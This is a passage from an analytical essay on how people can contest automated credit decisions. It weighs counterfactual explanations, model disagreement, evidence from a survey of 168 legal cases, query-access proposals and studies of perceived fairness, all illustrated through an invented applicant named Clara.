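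A lender may hold thousands of facts about Clara. The GDPR lets her have wrong ones corrected, but Wachter and colleagues pointed out that it did not require the lender to tell her which ones had affected the decision, so she might have to check them all. If the lender tells her it would have approved the loan with an income of €30,000, she can start by checking the income on record. She doesn't need to understand the model, and the lender doesn't have to reveal its formula or anyone else's data.

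A counterfactual is also more definite than some other explanations, because it gives the model's actual output for a particular set of inputs. LIME fits a simple formula around one person's case, and that formula depends on how wide an area it covers. In an invented example by Wachter and colleagues, the fitted line slopes upwards for one width and downwards for another.

Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, since a single one may concern the wrong fact. They wanted these to be available on request for every automated decision, including those in which a person also took part. The lender would have to compute them when it made the decision or keep a copy of the model. They conceded that counterfactuals provide no statistical evidence of bias. An explanation of the model would also matter little if a loan officer answered Clara's challenge by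 ignoring the model and making a new decision.

### Two ways to misjudge an applicant

Freiesleben and colleagues agree that Clara should get the loan if her payslip shows that the lender refused her because of a wrong figure. But the payslip is what overturns the refusal, and they argue that a counterfactual without such evidence is not enough to overturn it.

Their argument uses two definitions of the right decision. Let *y* be 1 if Clara would repay and 0 if she would not. Let *x* be the true facts about her, of the kinds the lender uses, and *p*(*x*) the probability that someone with those facts repays. The right decision about Clara herself is to lend if *y* = 1, and the right decision given her facts is to lend if *p*(*x*) > 0.9. The lender knows neither *y* nor *p*(*x*), so it applies the 0.9 threshold to the model's estimate of *p*(*x*), which is based on records that may be wrong.

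Suppose 94 of every 100 people with Clara's true facts repay. The refusal then misjudges what her facts warrant, even if she is one of the six who would not repay. If only 85 of 100 repay, the refusal is right given her facts, but it still misjudges Clara if she is one of the 85. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision "epistemically contestable" if it misjudges what the person's facts warrant and "normatively contestable" if it misjudges the person. Both definitions are relative to the lender's own aims. Clara might also object that the 0.9 threshold is too strict, but the researchers do not address that dispute.

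### Why an error nearby does not settle Clara's case

An explanation can make a model look absurd without showing that the decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three kinds of explanation, each of which can conflict with a common rule of thumb. A counterfactual may show that the model treats two nearly identical applicants differently. LIME may show that a higher income lowers someone's score. An anchor, a set of facts that almost always produces the same answer among similar applicants, may conflict with other facts that should be enough for the opposite answer.

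They use a simple invented scenario to prove that the decision can be right despite such a conflict. Each applicant has a number *x* between 0 and 1 and repays with probability *x*. The lender approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 0.5. Its model is badly wrong, estimating 2*x* for applicants with *x* below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* for everyone else. The table follows their examples, with slightly different numbers.

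| Explanation | Applicant | What looks wrong | Where the error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | At 0.20, refused | The model approves someone at 0.26 | The approval at 0.26, since that person will probably not repay |
| LIME | At 0.60, approved | The estimate falls as *x* rises | The estimates nearby, although every decision between 0.5 and 0.7 is right |
| Anchor | At 0.55, approved | The model approves everyone from 0.26 to 0.74, although an *x* below 0.5 should be enough for a refusal | The approvals below 0.5 |

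All three applicants got the right decision. The counterfactual comes closest to being useful, because if two applicants deserve the same decision and get different ones, exactly one of those decisions is wrong. But the refused applicant cannot tell from the explanation whether the lender should have approved her or refused the other applicant.

The example for anchors proves less than it seems to. The applicant at 0.55 does not fall under the rule about people below 0.5. If Clara met a condition that really was sufficient for approval, her refusal would be wrong, and she could show this with the condition and the refusal letter, without an anchor. But she would have to prove that the condition is sufficient, and rules of thumb often have exceptions. Large debts can outweigh a high salary, and a lender has a good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old.

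Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate these conflicts with a public dataset of 1,000 German borrowers, 700 of them good risks and 300 bad. They trained a decision tree, which sorts applicants by yes-or-no questions, and looked for the refused applicant whose result was easiest to change. That person had asked for 1,344 and would have got the loan if they had asked for 38 more. According to LIME, a larger request also raised this applicant's chances.

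It is hard to see why a larger loan would be safer. But the researchers had deliberately let the tree grow without limit, and it classified only 68% of new applicants correctly. Approving everyone would have been right 70% of the time. The example shows that such contradictions can occur, but not how common they are in lenders' models. A contradiction this strange should still lead someone to look at the file, and it may well meet the lower standard that Huang and Grote set for starting a review.

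### Evidence about Clara's own case

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence they consider strong enough to reverse a decision. The lender may have used wrong inputs or left out an important fact, or equally good models may disagree about the applicant.

#### Wrong inputs

Suppose Clara proves that she earns €42,000 and the lender runs her application again. If her score rises from 0.85 to 0.93, the lender misjudged her facts when it refused the loan, assuming the model decides correctly when its inputs are correct. The lender can hardly dispute that assumption without casting doubt on the model it uses for everyone else. If her score rises only to 0.88, the record was wrong, but the refusal stands on the lender's own terms.

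Even if the counterfactual is true and the model would approve Clara at €30,000, the lender has to rerun the application to check that it would also approve her at €42,000. It normally would, but the German example shows that models can behave strangely. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see their data and test a limited number of other inputs.

Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion with an invented applicant called Aisha. Her bank refuses her a mortgage because it has her debt-to-income ratio wrong. Such errors tend to be random, so the bank cannot know in advance which counterfactual would expose this one. Huang and Grote recommend that the bank check its record with her instead. This is the better method if the bank used twenty facts, but if it used thousands, Wachter and colleagues' argument is still good, because Aisha could use a few counterfactuals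 to decide where to start checking.

#### Facts left out

Suppose instead that Clara's record is correct and that 85 of every 100 people with the same record repay. Her brother is willing to guarantee the loan, but the lender's form did not ask about guarantors. If 95 of every 100 such applicants with a guarantor repay, the refusal was right given the facts the lender had, but wrong once the guarantor is taken into account. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal here to the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence.

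Huang and Grote give a medical example where a counterfactual helps. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can see from the counterfactual which pattern the model applied to him, and his diagnosis explains why the pattern doesn't fit. However, he needs to know a good deal about iron, anaemia and his own condition to make this argument.

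Freiesleben and colleagues also offer a proof that ideal predictions based on more facts lead, on average, to no more wrong decisions about people. The proof works if the threshold is 0.5, but not if a lender requires a 0.9 probability of repayment. Suppose that 100 applicants look alike and 92 of them will repay. The lender approves them all and is wrong about 8. It then learns a fact that divides them into two groups of 50. Everyone in the first group will repay, but only 42 people in the second will. Since 42/50 is 0.84, the lender refuses the whole second group and is wrong about the 42 who would have repaid.

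If the lender earns €1,000 on each repaid loan and loses €9,000 on each unrepaid one, its profit nevertheless rises from €20,000 to €50,000. More evidence helps the lender pursue its own aims, so it has good reason to consider Clara's guarantor. But more evidence does not guarantee that the lender will wrongly refuse fewer people.

The lender probably has no statistics on applicants whose brothers guarantee their loans, so Clara must explain why the guarantee matters, and an employee must judge her argument. The employee should remember that Clara will mention only facts in her favour. Freiesleben and colleagues think that lenders should be most willing to hear such evidence when the model predicts poorly or its prediction for the applicant is especially uncertain.

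#### Disagreement among equally good models

Engineers make many choices when they build a model. Some reflect knowledge of lending, some follow convention, and some are arbitrary, such as the random number used to start training. Other choices might have produced a model that was just as accurate overall but gave Clara a different answer.

Suppose the lender builds ten models by the same process, varying these choices at random, and four of them would approve her. Given her facts, either approval or refusal is right. If approval is right, six of the ten models misjudge her, and if refusal is right, four do. The estimated chance that a model drawn from this process misjudges what her facts warrant is therefore at least 0.4. In general, if a share *a* of the models would approve her, the chance is at least

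min(*a*, 1 − *a*)

This result assumes that Clara's inputs are correct and that the lender's own model is a random draw from the same process. It also assumes that the lender has no good reason to think its model better than the others and did not choose the comparison models with her case in mind. Ten models give only a rough estimate. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/10) ≈ 0.15, so the true share of models that would approve her could plausibly be from 10% to 70%.

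The 0.4 is not the probability that Clara's refusal was wrong. If the refusal was right, the mistaken models are the four that would approve her, not the model that refused her. The guaranteed minimum cannot exceed 0.5, so this calculation alone cannot show that a refusal was probably wrong. If every model refused her, the refusal could still be wrong, since they may all have learned the same mistake from the same records. Freiesleben and colleagues count disagreement among the grounds for reversal, but it is a better reason to begin a review than to reverse the decision.

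The reviewer should also look at the spread of the scores. If they range from 0.88 to 0.92, the models broadly agree about Clara, who is simply close to the threshold. If they range from 0.60 to 0.97, the lender knows little about people like her and should look for more evidence before refusing. Building several good models costs more than building one, but the lender would do it only once for each version. Freiesleben and colleagues did not test model disagreement on the German data, so their paper gives no estimate of how often such disagreement would help a refused borrower.

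### When an accurate refusal is still unfair

Freiesleben and colleagues set bias aside. They define a correct decision by the rate at which people repay, and earlier unfairness can affect that rate. Suppose lenders used to charge borrowers in Clara's district more interest, and more of those borrowers defaulted because of the higher payments. A model that learned this pattern might be correct by their definition to refuse her, but she would still have a reason to object.

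Huang and Grote think counterfactuals can be strong evidence of discrimination. If the lender would have approved Clara with a different ethnic origin and everything else the same, she can demand a review, even if some smaller change would also have got her the loan. The objection about nearby errors has little force here. Clara doesn't have to show that the model was wrong about her ability to repay, because the lender should not have let her origin affect the decision at all.

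An applicant needs the right counterfactual, however. A model might refuse Clara, a woman from an ethnic minority, and approve her only if both her sex and her origin were different. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations of changes to check. A lender that decides which results to disclose can leave out the damaging one. Even a complete set of results would concern only Clara. To show that the lender disadvantages a whole group, she would need the kind of statistics that Mobley's lawyers are seeking.

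### Access to evidence in 168 legal cases

Stewart's survey of 168 legal disputes over algorithms provides some evidence on whether explanations are enough in practice. Stewart distinguishes five ways in which a challenge can fail, and Clara could encounter any of them:

- The lender does not tell her why it refused her.
- It tells her that her income was too low but gives her no way to check this.
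- She has a payslip that proves the error, but nobody will consider it.
- An employee considers it, but the lender has no standards for deciding when a challenge succeeds.
- The lender admits the error and leaves the refusal in place.

An explanation solves only the first of these problems.

Courts, regulators or the parties had resolved 120 of the cases. People who had obtained at least some evidence about how the system behaved, such as its inputs, its outputs or patterns in its results, succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, compared with 1 of 11 for people without it. The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Among people with evidence, the success rate was 94% both with a detailed explanation and with none. All four cases in which people had a detailed explanation but no evidence failed.

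Stewart says the survey does not show that access to evidence causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and people may drop a case when the evidence reveals nothing wrong. A strong case may also persuade a judge both to order disclosure and to rule for the plaintiff. Stewart's sources included regulators' published enforcement actions, which are mostly successes, and 17 of the 28 cases without access were still unresolved.

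The classification of the cases adds to the uncertainty. Stewart classified all of them alone, then reclassified 50 two weeks later and reached the same result on access in 47. This measures Stewart's consistency, but not whether anyone else would have agreed. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims, and no access if their claims were general. Plaintiffs with specific claims probably have stronger cases anyway, so this rule builds part of the association into the data.

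Some of the victories were orders to disclose an algorithm, so access and success were the same event. Three of the cases that failed without access were brought by Uber and Lyft drivers and ended because of arbitration agreements, regardless of the drivers' evidence. The counts also vary within the paper. Another table gives 1 success in 13 cases without access, and the full list of cases gives 1 in 14, partly because the list records no access for three cases that the text describes as failing despite access.

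The gap is large on any of these counts, and it fits the argument that Clara needs her record more than an explanation of the model. But four failed cases are too few to show that good explanations are useless. Evidence was not always enough either. Courts examined the algorithms in six suits against online platforms, but the suits still failed because, according to Stewart, American law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

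### Letting Clara question the model

Stewart proposes letting the person affected choose which inputs to change and see what the model returns, and Huang and Grote propose a similar remedy. Under Stewart's version, Clara would have 30 days after the refusal to ask for access and could then submit up to 50 queries. The lender would have to run them on the version of the model that refused her, and if that version was missing, its absence would count in her favour. She would see scores but not the model's internal workings. If describing the same job in different words raised her score above the threshold, she would have grounds for an appeal, and the lender would have to justify the difference.

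Huang and Grote would add a case worker, because a layperson may not know what to ask. Clara might use all her queries on her age and address and never think to ask about her income. A case worker who had seen similar refusals could suggest checking the record first.

Some queries would help the applicant much more than others. A query that uses her correct income bears directly on her own case. One that changes only her ethnic origin may reveal discrimination that the lender has to answer for. But if she learns that she would have got the loan by asking for €38 more, she has found only an error in how the system handles a similar application, not necessarily an error in her own refusal.

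One objection is that outsiders could use the answers to copy the model. Stewart considers 50 queries too few for this, but they can still reveal a lot. Suppose Clara knows that the lowest income at which the lender would approve her is between €20,000 and €52,000. Each query can halve the range, so ten queries narrow it to about €31, and 50 queries would let her do this for five inputs. She still would not know how the inputs work together, but 1,000 applicants who pooled their queries would have 50,000 answers. Stewart proposes that lenders watch for coordinated queries. A lender could also return only "approved" or "refused", which reveals less but makes smaller effects harder to detect.

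Queries can also reveal sensitive information about other people. Huang and Grote report that the technical protections against such leaks work only if the number of queries is limited, although every additional query improves Clara's chance of finding what she needs.

Applicants might also learn to look creditworthy without becoming so. Clara can test how the model responds to an income of €60,000, but falsely claiming that income won't help her if the lender asks for payslips. The risk is greater when nobody verifies the facts, and Huang and Grote note that already privileged people find it easiest to exploit such knowledge. For fraud detection, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests. Lenders could cheat too, by making the model behave better on test queries than on real applications, so Stewart also wants regulators to run unannounced tests.

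Stewart expects the cost to be modest, partly by comparison with disputes over American credit reports, which Stewart puts at about 8 million a year, at $5 to $10 each. That count looks much too low, since the CFPB's figures for Equifax and Experian alone total more than 21 million a year. Case workers would add to the expense, and Huang and Grote leave open how much is acceptable. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that if a lender cannot support people who contest its decisions, perhaps it should not automate those decisions.

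Rerunning the decision with corrected data, as Dana needed, would solve Clara's own problem much more simply. A rerun requires no case worker, reveals almost nothing about the model and is hard to abuse. Lenders could offer one to everyone who corrects a record, and keep wider querying for people whose complaint a rerun cannot resolve.

### Feeling fairly treated

A procedure can make people feel fairly treated without correcting many mistakes. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) studied perceived fairness in an experiment where 267 people read about a fictional procedure for approving loans. The descriptions varied in whether applicants received explanations, whether a person oversaw the software, and whether applicants could appeal. Some participants read about a loan for a holiday and others about a loan for a home.

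Explanations made people rate the information given to applicants as fairer, and a right to appeal made them rate the procedure as fairer. People who gave higher ratings on either measure also tended to have a better opinion of the process overall. Yurrita and colleagues found no evidence that human oversight or the purpose of the loan affected either rating. Further analysis suggested that oversight may even make a process seem less consistent and more biased, and that people may still feel applicants have little voice or influence when they can appeal. An earlier experiment they cite tested several appeal designs and found that none improved perceived fairness.

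These experiments do not measure whether appeals correct errors. The same description could fit an appeal that never changed a decision. Suppose one lender offers a friendly appeal but reverses only 1 of every 100 wrong refusals, while another quietly checks incomes against payslips and reverses 60. The first might well seem fairer, but Clara would have a much better chance of getting her loan from the second.

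Perceptions still matter, because someone who doesn't expect a fair hearing may never send in her payslip. In a later study, Yurrita and others interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes about what they would need to contest an automated decision. They wanted help understanding the decision, support in challenging it, and clarity about who was responsible. Clara's lender could partly meet these needs by giving her the name of an employee who can explain the refusal, read her payslip and run her application again.
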